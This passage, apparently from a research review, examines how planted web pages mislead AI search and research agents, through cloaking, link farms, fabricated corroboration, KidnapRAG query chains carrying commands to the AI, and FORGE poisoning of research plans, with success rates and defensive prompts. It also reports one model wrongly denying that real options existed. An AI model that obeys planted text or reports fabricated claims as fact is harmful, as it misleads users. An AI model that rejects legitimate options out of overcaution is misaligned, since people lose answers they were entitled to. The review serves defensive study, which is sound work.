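Cloaking means serving different text to different visitors at the same address. Spammers have long used it to show one page to search engines and another to people. Luo and colleagues point out that the software that research agents use to fetch pages also has recognisable features. A site could therefore show planted text only to agents, and a user who opened the citation would see a harmless page.

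Cloaking would undermine the most natural way to check a report, which is to look for its claims on the cited pages. A reader who can't find a claim there can't tell whether the agent invented it, the publisher has since changed the page, or the site showed the agent something else. Cloaking requires control of the site's server, so it suits attackers who publish their own pages and is not available to someone who comments on a Reddit thread.

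None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tests cloaking aimed at agents, so how well it works is unknown. Simpler methods have a similar effect. One attack in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) puts a claim in the description that a site supplies for its search listing, but not on the page itself. An agent that relies on snippets reads the claim, but a person who opens the page won't find it. Unlike cloaking, this leaves a mismatch between the listing and the page that anyone can check.

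Attackers can also put text on a page that people can't see. Luo and colleagues describe a large 2026 survey of prompt injections on real websites, which found that most were invisible to human readers.

### What happens on the live web

The experiments above insert text artificially, since planting it on real sites would mislead real people. Evidence from the live web is less systematic, but it shows that planting text on real sites is possible and that some people already do it.

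After an early version of the WARP paper became public, moderators of online communities about medical supplements said that people were already posting text there to influence AI answers. The moderators changed their practices in response, but their reports don't show how often such attempts have worked. The Cornell Tech researchers then simulated the attack with 460 questions adapted from related forums, again using Co-STORM and editing one page's snippet to recommend a supplement that does not exist. A search returned the altered text for 21.5% of questions, and 10% of all reports named the invented supplement. These rates are well below those for the original topics, probably because the questions were more varied, but bad answers to these questions could affect people's health.

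Low-quality pages reach agents even when no one is targeting the agents. In a sample of 8,933 highly ranked search results, Dong and colleagues found that 380, or 4.3%, came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a Qwen3-8B agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Turning search on reversed 46 of its yes-or-no answers, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment, though some reversals could be corrections. They describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page, exposed his private key and lost about $2,500.

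How long planted text survives depends on the site, and the Cornell Tech researchers did not measure it. A well-run forum might remove an obvious advert before a search engine indexes it, but less obvious text can last much longer. The researchers cite a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for more than a decade.

Search engines are the other line of defence. On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its policies. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) explains that the change extended existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones. Those rules already prohibited cloaking and link spam, according to SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole That Gurus Have Been Selling*.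 On the same day, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners who want to appear in its AI answers, with advice on original content and a list of misconceptions about GEO. So Google objects only to deceptive or manipulative GEO.

The policy covers Google's own AI answers, but it can also protect other companies' agents that take their results from Google, because a page that Google removes disappears from their results too. It offers much less protection against the other routes. Google is unlikely to remove a popular Reddit thread because of one planted sentence, and it can't easily detect a site that shows research agents a different page from the one it shows human visitors and Google's crawler. Google also has no control over a retriever that an organisation has downloaded and runs on its own documents.

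## Link farms and groups of sites that support one another

A link farm is a group of sites under common control that link to one another to look important or to hold a reader. Site owners built them long before research agents existed, because search engines count a link as a vote for the page it points to. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google and its score for ranking pages, PageRank. A vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others:

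PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain the formula by imagining someone who clicks on links at random and sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. A high score means this surfer lands on the page often. The average page scores about 1, and a page with no incoming links scores 0.15.

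Suppose a shop owner controls a shop page and ten other pages, and no outsider links to any of them. Each of the ten links only to the shop page, which links only to outside sites. The shop page then scores

0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.15 = 1.43

Now the owner replaces the shop page's outside links with links back to the ten pages. Their scores rise, so their votes for the shop page count for more, which raises their own scores again. The scores settle at

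shop page: 0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.587 = 5.14

each of the ten: 0.15 + 0.85 × 5.14 / 10 = 0.587

The mutual links multiply the shop page's score by 3.6, although no outsider has endorsed it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no arrangement of the same pages gives the shop page a higher score. They also showed that two owners can gain by cooperating. If two such shops link only to each other and drop their links to the supporting pages, each shop page scores 9.5. The total for all 22 pages is still 22, but more of it now goes to the two shop pages.

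The formula doesn't predict how well a link farm would do today, because Google combines PageRank with many other signals and keeps its methods for finding link farms secret. Search engines can also discount links that don't trace back to trusted sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that bloggers who often refer to one another produce a pattern similar to a link farm's, so mutual links don't prove manipulation.

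### Links as pages to open next

For an agent that has already opened a page, a link also offers something to read next. Unlike the imaginary surfer, who clicks at random, an agent reads a link's description and decides whether it looks useful. A farm built for agents therefore needs supporting pages worth reading, and its links lead outwards from the page the agent is likely to find first. In a classic farm, the supporting pages can be nearly empty because only ranking software has to process them, and their links point towards the page the owner wants people to see.

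Ye and colleagues tested this design in May 2026. They call the general idea of optimising a group of pages together EcoGEO, and the group they built TRACE. They took shopping questions from existing test sets and invented a plausible product for each one. Each product had a seed page, a poisoned page that an attacker wants the agent to read early so that it shapes what the agent looks for later. The seed page looked like a buying guide. It introduced the product as one option, summarised its features and linked to further reading.

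The links led to six kinds of supporting page: an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. Since all six came from one product description, they agreed on every feature, and they also referred to one another.

The agent ran on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen-3.6-27B, and could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. Its first search returned nine genuine Google results and one planted result, always in fifth position. Ye and colleagues compared TRACE with a single official-looking page, the same page rewritten by a GEO method, and six optimised pages that did not link to one another. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the agent recommended the invented product. The 64 SafeSearch questions come from Dong and colleagues' test set, and the 121 E-Commerce questions come from another study.

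| Model | Questions | One page | One page with GEO | Six unlinked pages | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | SafeSearch | 35.9 | 35.9 | 39.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | E-Commerce | 56.2 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SafeSearch | 40.6 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | E-Commerce | 52.9 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | SafeSearch | 39.1 | 31.2 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | E-Commerce | 61.2 | 49.6 | 70.2 | 74.4 |

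TRACE did best in every row, but some of its leads over the six unlinked pages are small. Its 7.8-point lead with Claude on SafeSearch is a difference of five questions, and Ye and colleagues neither repeated the runs nor tested for statistical significance. TRACE's advantage over a single page is better established. On another 1,000 questions with GPT-5.1, TRACE raised recommendations from 59.0% to 73.9%, while none of three ways of rewriting the single page improved on the original.

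Followed links can explain only part of the rise in recommendations. GPT-5.1 followed a link from one planted page to another on 9.4% of the SafeSearch questions, yet its recommendations rose by 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these links on none of the SafeSearch questions and 1.7% of the E-Commerce questions, but its recommendations rose by 12 to 16 points.

More likely, much of the gain came from the seed page looking like what the agent was searching for. Someone asking which earbuds to buy needs a buying guide more than a manufacturer's website. On the SafeSearch questions, GPT-5.1 opened the planted result after its first search 42.2% of the time with TRACE, compared with 14.1% for the single page. Appearing authoritative may also have helped. In the example Ye and colleagues print, the seed page's web address resembles the name of Consumer Reports, a well-known American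 product-testing organisation.

### What the links and extra pages add

To isolate the effect of links, Ye and colleagues made GPT-5.1 open the seed page first, so the page's appeal in the search results no longer mattered. They tested a buying guide and a review as the seed page, each with and without links. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Seed page | Questions | Recommended: no links | Recommended: links | Searched for product by name: no links | Searched for product by name: links | Followed a link |
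|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying guide | SafeSearch | 76.6 | 89.1 | 50.0 | 46.9 | 29.7 |
| Buying guide | E-Commerce | 70.2 | 93.4 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 25.6 |
| Review | SafeSearch | 75.0 | 82.8 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 0.0 |
| Review | E-Commerce | 81.8 | 87.6 | 47.9 | 40.5 | 6.6 |

Adding links raised recommendations in all four comparisons. In the third row, they rose even though the agent never followed a link. That difference is only five questions and could be chance, but a page that links to an official site and an expert article may also look better supported even if the agent opens neither.

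The agent also searched for the product by name less often when the page had links, by 3 to 9 points. This small drop matters because a follow-up search could return other people's pages, while following a link lets the attacker choose the agent's next source. TRACE as a whole had the opposite effect. On the SafeSearch questions, GPT-5.1 searched for the product by name 35.9% of the time, up from 20.3% with a single page, probably because many more agents had read about the product.

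GPT-5.1 recommended the product more often when there were more supporting pages. With one, three and six of them, it did so on 45.3%, 50.0% and 67.2% of SafeSearch questions, and on 55.4%, 59.5% and 71.9% of E-Commerce questions. With only one, the E-Commerce rate was no higher than for a single page with no seed page. More pages give the agent more apparent sources. After the first search, the experiment's software also planted whichever supporting page best matched the agent's new query, so a larger group made a close match more likely.

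The attack worked more often when the agent could read more. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit from three searches and three pages to seven of each, recommendations rose from 51.6% to 68.8% on SafeSearch and from 55.4% to 76.9% on E-Commerce. The agent also followed planted links far more often. Extra searches weakened Dong and colleagues' attack, which planted a page only in the first search, but in Ye and colleagues' attack every further search returned more planted text.

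The experiment's main limitation is that Ye and colleagues gave the attacker a place in every set of results, so they did not test whether the pages would have ranked there on their own. Position mattered less than might be expected, since tenth place worked about as well as fifth, and first place worked worst. If the agent searched for the invented product by name, it received only the attacker's pages. This may be realistic for a product nobody has heard of, but a search for an established product would normally also find independent reviews and complaints.

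### When planted pages agree

Some evidence suggests that a group of planted pages can succeed without this help. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese television investigation from March 2026 involving a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9. The investigators published invented expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials on the web, and several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations. These pages had to reach the chatbots on their own, although one case can't show how often this works.

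The fake reviews and testimonials provided what looked like corroboration, meaning agreement between sources, which counts as evidence only if the sources are independent.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen et al., June 2026) measured how often fabricated corroboration persuades agents to recommend an attacker's product or service. Chen and co-workers replaced some of the top search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They tested 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, Gemini 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

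A single page posing as an institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average. Three pages that agreed without mentioning one another, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, succeeded in 24.8%. The most successful version, at 37.2%, was a chain in which a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both. This is odd, because the citations show that the later pages depend on the first, so a careful reader would count the chain as a single source.

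A further test with Gemini 3 Flash compared different sources that agreed with repeated copies of one source. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Showing the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. So the model discounted obvious copies but treated different-looking pages as independent sources.

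*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (November 2026) found a similar weakness in models that judged claims from news reports supplied to them. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of false claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three copies of that report from three outlets. It accepted none when all three copies came from one outlet. The corresponding figures for phi4 were 21%, 90% and 62%, so repetition alone also raised its acceptance rate. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the claims from a single report, so copies could not have raised its rate much further.

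When told that all three copies had one original source, Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their verdicts. Gemini Pro overcorrected and rejected every claim, including true ones about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

Of the 13 models Chen and co-workers tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice. It pointed out that the planted results might be coordinated and based its answer on the other results. But it also rejected real options. In a separate test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent framework, it denied in 8 of 10 cases that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on existed, even though the test contained no planted results.

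### The same false claim at three levels

The research above compares different numbers and kinds of planted page. Bi and colleagues, in results published in September 2026, kept the number of pages fixed and changed how convincing they were. They invented 154 brands in eight categories, including sunscreen, power banks and baby food, and wrote five poisoned pages for each brand at each of three levels:

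- At the direct level, personal posts or community pages simply made the false claim, with little support.
- At the camouflaged level, the same claim appeared inside a plausible guide, ranking or review that was partly accurate.
- At the corroborated level, the pages added ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback, so that they seemed to confirm one another.

This came to 770 poisoned pages per level, which Bi and colleagues mixed with 72,039 real web pages. Early versions of the corroborated pages repeated words such as "official" and "certified", but the repetition made the agents more suspicious. The final versions used such words sparingly and spread the apparent support over several kinds of page.

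Ten models answered the same 120 questions in Chinese. Half were requests for a comparison or recommendation, and half were requests to check a brand. Search results showed only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read any of its text. Each agent worked once with a standard prompt and once with a defensive prompt, which warned of fake reviews and told the agent to check unfamiliar brands against independent sources and to admit when evidence was weak.

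The table counts only runs in which the agent saw an invented brand on a poisoned page. It gives the percentage of those runs that ended with the agent recommending the brand, even weakly.

| Model | Standard: direct | Standard: camouflaged | Standard: corroborated | Defensive: direct | Defensive: camouflaged | Defensive: corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 33.3 |
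| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 47.6 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 43.8 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 29.7 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7 | 59.3 | 69.4 | 35.5 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
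| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1 | 67.7 | 64.5 | 26.6 | 36.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 37.5 |
| Average | 43.4 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 28.6 | 36.2 | 38.8 |

On average, agents recommended the invented brands more often as the pages became more convincing, but the pattern is uneven. Only 64 of the 120 questions were linked to an invented brand, so each figure probably rests on about 60 runs, and small differences between models mean little. The step from camouflaged to corroborated pages added only about three points to the average. This is compatible with the stronger effect of agreement in the test with Gemini 3 Flash, because Bi and colleagues wrote five pages per brand at every level, so even the bare claims could appear on several pages.

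The more convincing pages had a clearer effect on whether agents noticed anything wrong. Another model, GPT-5.5, rated from 0 to 2 how well each agent recognised that the evidence was unverifiable or only seemed independent. With the standard prompt, the average fell from 1.02 for direct claims to 0.33 for corroborated ones. The defensive prompt raised recognition for every model, but the average was still 0.51 points lower for corroborated claims than for direct ones. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

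### Checking, changing course and defensive prompts

An agent that believes a planted page can still correct itself if it checks further. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a genuine page it had not yet read. With the standard prompt, agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they had seen the brand. The defensive prompt raised the rate to 17%, and the rate was almost identical at all three levels of corroboration. Less checking therefore does not explain why agents recommended more of the corroborated brands.

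The 17% may understate how often agents tried to check, because an agent that looked for independent reviews and found none did not count as having checked. Genuine pages are unlikely to discuss a brand that doesn't exist. Yet finding no independent reviews is a good reason for doubt. In one printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared Nike's children's shoes with an invented brand's. It noted that its information came mainly from an encyclopedia anyone could edit and an article that read like an advert, and that it had found no independent test.

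The study provides much less evidence on whether checking an invented brand leads an agent to drop it after first accepting it. With the defensive prompt, agents that had accepted a brand and then checked it dropped it in 9 of 11 cases for direct claims, 6 of 9 for camouflaged ones and 2 of 3 for corroborated ones. With the standard prompt, there were only two such cases per level. Bi and colleagues also point out a weakness in their counting method. In one example, an agent criticised a page for recommending a brand, and the software recorded this as the agent's own recommendation. The run then counted as a recovery, although the agent may never have believed the page.

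Still, the defensive prompt reduced final recommendations of invented brands from about 47% to 35%, averaged over the three levels. Kimi K3 improved greatly, while GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed. Chen and co-workers also tested a defensive prompt, on three models, and found similar limits. The attack's success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

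In Bi and colleagues' experiment, agents with the defensive prompt made 1.8 more searches and page visits per question and used about 25% more text. Their answers were also less useful for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a two-point scale.

Bi and colleagues also tested Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B with explicit reasoning on and off. They measured how often each model recommended an invented brand in runs where it had seen one. With the defensive prompt in place, reasoning cut this rate from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

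## Pages that redirect later searches and the research plan

Agents seldom followed the links in Ye and colleagues' product pages, but an attacker can also influence what an agent searches for. A follow-up query often contains words from something the agent has just read, like the governor's name in the Hawaii example. If a page supplies a rare enough name, the next search may return only the attacker's pages. Some agents read before they plan, so a few poisoned pages can change which topics they set out to research.

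### A chain of suggested searches

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leads an agent through a series of rare searches. The attacker first asks the agent the target question and notes the queries it displays while working. The attacker then publishes seed pages that repeat the wording of each query, so that they rank well when another user asks the same question.

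A seed page mentions the facts that the agent is looking for but presents them as errors, and it gives the agent a different query to run. This query contains an invented name, so no genuine page matches it. The search returns the attacker's linking pages, each with a reason to continue and another query. After as many as four of these steps, the agent reaches a last page, which supplies the attacker's answer and a command to give it. The reading path has this form:

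expected query → seed page → rare query → linking page → another rare query → … → last page

Only the seed pages depend on the question. The attacker can reuse the rest of the chain for any target, because the agent always enters it through the same invented name.

In one example, the user asked whether two plants were both orchids. After reading a seed page, the agent stopped looking up plants and searched for a famous quotation by a person who does not exist. Its next searches were all about that person. Under two simpler attacks, which inserted the answer directly, the agent returned to the original question and searched for the second plant.

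The pages in this chain contain commands addressed to the AI, so the attack is a form of prompt injection. This makes the pages easier to recognise as an attack than the product pages, which contained only information.

### How well the chain worked

In tests published in July 2026, Choi and colleagues used two agent designs: ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker, a research agent built around reasoning models. They took 100 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, three collections in which each answer requires facts from several documents. They added the poisoned pages to a fixed set of documents.

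They also ran seven earlier attacks with the same number of pages per query and the same method of making those pages rank. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the attacker's chosen phrase, next to the best result from any of the seven.

| Agent and model | HotpotQA: KidnapRAG | HotpotQA: best other | MuSiQue: KidnapRAG | MuSiQue: best other | 2Wiki: KidnapRAG | 2Wiki: best other |
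|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 39 | 35 | 66 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 64 | 16 | 78 | 21 | 62 | 18 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 57 | 18 | 46 | 8 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23 | 9 | 53 | 7 | 39 | 10 |

With Qwen2.5, an older attack that makes the agent's task look finished did almost as well as KidnapRAG, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. The KidnapRAG figures also use the chain length that worked best for each combination, which could account for such a small lead. In the other nine combinations, KidnapRAG led by 14 to 57 points, which is too much to explain that way.

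The sequence of pages seems to matter more than their text. For WebThinker with QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 19% without the linking pages and to 9% without the seed pages. Merging the whole chain into a single document reduced it to 6%. Longer chains helped only up to three linking pages, which gave the 51% rate, and adding a fourth reduced it to 31%.

One variant of the attack left out the last page, so the attacker's phrase never appeared. For ReAct with Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, misdirecting the agent's searches was still enough to reduce the share of correct answers from 68% to 24%, nearly as low as with the full attack (20%). The drop was smaller for WebThinker with QwQ-32B, from 71% to 61%.

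Choi and colleagues also compared the agents' reasoning on 1,200 attacked questions with their reasoning in clean runs. Failed attacks disturbed the reasoning nearly as much as successful ones, with an average departure from the clean run of 0.34 against 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was much larger on a second measure, how far the reasoning had moved towards the attacker's answer and away from the correct one, which was −0.01 for failed attacks and 0.31 for successful ones.

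Three existing defences, applied at every step, had mixed results. On HotpotQA, they lowered the attack's success rate against QwQ-32B from 51% to between 10% and 18%. Against Llama-3.3, two of them lowered the rate from 64% to 22% and 40%, but with the third it was 66%.

### Why displayed queries help the attacker

Choi and colleagues point out that several commercial services show users the agent's search queries and parts of its reasoning. An attacker can use this information to write a seed page for a search the agent is likely to repeat, which largely removes the guesswork that makes it hard to get new pages into the results.

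To measure how much seeing the agent's queries and reasoning helps an attacker, the researchers repeated the WebThinker tests without that access. With QwQ-32B, the attack's success rates on the three question sets fell from 51% to 38%, from 57% to 30%, and from 46% to 36%. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, they fell from 53% to 33% on MuSiQue and from 39% to 24% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but stayed at 23% on HotpotQA.

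Hiding the queries would therefore make the attack harder without preventing it, and would also make it harder for users to notice. A user who sees an agent looking up a stranger's famous quotation to answer a question about orchids has an obvious reason to stop the run. Hidden queries can also leak in other ways. Luo and colleagues cite research that inferred users' prompts from the order in which an agent visited sites and the pattern of its network traffic. But that requires access to the traffic, which someone who only publishes pages does not have.

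### Staying on a false trail

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to keep on a false trail. In the November 2026 study described earlier, Xiao and Yu tested a similar situation without an attacker. They gave agents either a search history containing ten steps of work on a dead end or a neutral history of the same length and structure. They counted how often the agents changed course and found documents for a more productive approach.

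Nine of the ten models took part. After the neutral history, every model except Qwen3-Next changed course in all runs. After the dead end, those eight still changed course in more than 80% of runs, and their rates fell by between zero (MiniMax M2.5) and 17 percentage points (GLM-5). Qwen3-Next's rate fell by 63.5 points. It made no detectable difference whether the agent believed it had done the earlier work itself or taken it over from someone else.

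Most recent models can leave an unproductive path on their own. KidnapRAG is a harder test than Xiao and Yu's experiment, where the dead end produced nothing useful, because every search on KidnapRAG's false trail returns new instructions to continue.

KidnapRAG also aims at a wrong answer. It shows how a page can redirect an agent's searches, but not that this can happen while the report stays accurate. The same method could in principle work with accurate pages, though Choi and colleagues did not test this. In the bus example, a manufacturer might publish a page that uses its own trade name for a hydrogen refuelling method. An agent that looked up the name would find mostly the manufacturer's other pages, all of them true, and would spend its searches on hydrogen.

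### Changing the list of subtasks

A chain of suggested searches changes what the agent reads one query at a time, but if the attacker can influence the agent's research plan, a single change affects every search that follows from it.

The open research agent gpt-researcher plans in a way that allows this. It first runs a search on the root question, then uses the results to divide the question into subtasks. It searches separately for each subtask, writes a short report on each, and combines these into the final report. With Q for the root question and D₀ for the results of the first search,

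subtasks = planner(Q, D₀)

If D₀ contains poisoned pages, one of the subtasks may be about the attacker's topic. A search for that subtask is then more likely to return other poisoned pages, since they cover the same topic. The short report based on them goes into the final report even if every other subtask is clean.

Pan and colleagues built their attack, FORGE, around this step. For each question, they wrote five documents that together make one argument. Each document moves from an uncontroversial premise to a claim. Later documents present earlier claims as established findings, and the fifth concludes with the story the attacker wants in the report. None contains a command to the agent.

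In one published example, the agent was asked about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted story was that conventional magnetic fusion had failed and "sonofusion" was taking over. The agent created a subtask on sonofusion. By the end of the run, 86% of the documents it had retrieved contained planted content, and 77% of its subtasks reflected that story. This was one of the more successful attacks.

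The main experiment, published in July 2026, covered 25 questions. The agent used o4-mini for planning, gpt-4o-mini for searching and filtering, and gpt-4.1 for writing. For each subtask, the researchers took real web results, added the planted documents and ranked them all with a formula:

score = 0.4 × word match + 0.6 × similarity in meaning

They kept only as many documents as the web search had returned. A planted document therefore had to push out a genuine one.

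### The PRISM score

Pan and colleagues measured the damage with PRISM, short for Poisoning Report Impact Severity Metric. A language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, extracts 30 claims from the report and ten from each planted document. It then decides whether each claim in the report matches any planted claim, and sorts the report's claims into five types. Each type has a weight reflecting how strongly Pan and colleagues expect it to influence a reader. The examples here are invented, from the bus question:

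| Type of claim | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | The depot can refuel 20 hydrogen buses an hour |
| Prescriptive | 5 | The council should begin with a hydrogen trial |
| Evaluative | 6 | Hydrogen buses suit hilly routes better |
| Causal | 7 | Long charging times cause cancelled services |
| Framing | 8 | The choice is mainly about refuelling speed |

PRISM is the weight of the matching claims as a share of the weight of all claims:

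PRISM = Σ w(c) over matching claims / Σ w(c) over all claims

Suppose a report has ten factual claims and five of each of the other four types. The total weight is 10 × 4 + 5 × (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) = 170. If two factual, three causal and three framing claims match the planted documents, their weight is 2 × 4 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 8 = 53, and PRISM is 53/170, or 31%. Without weights, the share would be 8/30, or 27%.

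Pan and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and did not test them on readers. They tried five other ways of weighting the claims, and none changed the overall pattern. Human annotators agreed with the language model on 95% of 300 decisions about whether the planted documents had influenced a claim. A matching claim may be slanted without being false.

### Effects of topic and depth

With five planted documents, the PRISM score averaged 26.4% over the 25 questions. Each row of the table gives the average for five questions of one kind.

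| Kind of question | 1 planted document | 3 planted documents | 5 planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a trend | 19.6 | 30.7 | 35.1 |
| Factual survey | 20.0 | 29.9 | 33.5 |
| Historical development | 5.1 | 24.3 | 30.9 |
| Controversial issue | 9.7 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| Comparison of methods | 8.8 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Average | 12.6 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

Forecasts were the most vulnerable, perhaps because few settled facts exist to contradict a planted claim. Comparisons were the least vulnerable. A question that names the things to compare already sets much of the research plan, so the attacker has less to change. The council's question about electric and hydrogen buses does this, whereas a request for an overview of clean public transport would leave the agent to choose the options. Each row has only five questions, so the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance.

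Pan and colleagues used a subset of ten questions to test how the structure of the argument affected the results. This subset was more vulnerable than the full set, so its scores can be compared only with one another. Five documents that only supported the attacker's story scored 20.6%. The score rose to 27.9% when each document included reasoning that led to its claim, and to 38.5% when the documents also built on one another. This fits the earlier finding that planted pages persuaded agents most easily when they cited one another.

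gpt-researcher can also repeat the cycle, using each short report to generate new questions and another round of searches. Pan and colleagues call the number of rounds the research depth. With three planted documents, the PRISM score stayed between 13% and 16% at all four depths they tried. That is well below the 23.6% that three documents averaged in the tests by topic, so scores evidently vary a good deal from one experiment to another.

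Extra rounds did change the form of the planted material. In shallow runs it appeared mostly as framing, but from the second round onwards more of it appeared as factual claims. In a report on solar cells, the planted story was that perovskite, a leading technology, had failed and that films made from proteins would replace it. A shallow run described this as a general shift. A deeper run reported invented field tests and gave a figure for the efficiency the perovskite panels had lost.

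Repeated summarising may explain this, since summaries tend to keep an argument's premises and drop the argument. Readers may be more likely to notice a sweeping statement about an industry than a numerical test result. PRISM gives factual claims half the weight of framing claims, so it may understate the harm in deeper runs.

### Separating the plan from the documents

Planted documents could raise the score by changing the list of subtasks, or by giving the agent more planted text to read for each subtask. Both happen together in a normal run, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects by using the subtask list from one run in another.

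They took one list of subtasks from runs with a single planted document and another from runs with five. They then held each list fixed and added either one or five planted documents to the searches for its subtasks. The table gives the PRISM score for each of the four combinations, averaged over the 25 questions.

| Where the subtask list came from | 1 planted document in the searches | 5 planted documents in the searches |
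|---|---|---|
| Runs with 1 planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Runs with 5 planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the weakly poisoned plan, adding four more planted documents did not change the score. Changing only the plan raised the score by 8.7 points. Changing the plan and adding the documents raised it by 15.4 points, so the extra documents added 6.7 points, but only when the plan sent the agent looking for them.

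Pan and colleagues explain that under the weaker plan, the agent's searches rarely concern the attacker's topic, so the extra documents have little effect. The way they built the documents supports this. Runs with one planted document always used the first of the five, which contains only the opening premise of the argument. The planner had not seen the attacker's conclusion, so it was unlikely to create a subtask about it. The two plans were therefore based on different content as well as different amounts of it. The researchers counted 22% of subtasks as reflecting the planted story with one document and 30% with five, a modest difference compared with the change in the score.

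More surprisingly, the strongly poisoned plan reached 22.8% with only the first document in the searches, possibly because a plan can contain claims as well as topics. A subtask such as "explain why sonofusion overtook magnetic fusion" already contains the attacker's conclusion as a premise, and the model may write its report to fit that conclusion even when it finds little evidence.

The stronger plan with five documents scored 29.5% here but 26.4% in the main experiment, which used the same conditions. If the same conditions can produce scores three points apart, the 6.7-point effect of the extra documents is uncertain. The effect of the plan is easier to trust because it is larger and appears in both columns.

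Zhu and colleagues also found that extra documents had little effect in their experiment with false conclusions. Going from one planted document to five raised the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion only from 54.7% to 58.3%. The number of poisoned pages had a clear effect in some of the tests with invented products, but it appears to matter much less when the additional pages don't change what the agent looks for.

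Removing poisoned pages after the agent has made its plan may therefore be too late, because the subtasks based on them would remain and the agent would search for genuine pages on those subtasks. For this reason, Pan and colleagues' defence acts on the planning step. It reduced the score more than the defences they tried at the retrieval step.

Pan and colleagues did not run a version of the transplant with the poisoned plan but no planted documents in the later searches. That version would come closest to an accurate but steered report, because the attacker would control only the choice of subtasks and every page the agent read for them would be genuine. They also scored the claims in the reports, not the mix of sources, so the experiment does not show which genuine pages the agent missed.

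### What simulated retrieval leaves out

The ranking formula scores documents by how well their words and meaning match a search, and the author of a planted document controls both. A real search engine also considers a site's reputation, the age of a page and signs of spam. Pan and colleagues say readers should therefore treat their scores as an upper bound.

The attack also depends on the attacker's page appearing in the results of the first search, before the plan exists. That search is usually about the whole root question, where a new page faces the most competition from established sites. KidnapRAG has an easier target because it can aim its seed pages at later, narrower queries. Choi and colleagues likewise assumed that a search engine would index their pages, and they did not account for spam filters or site reputation.

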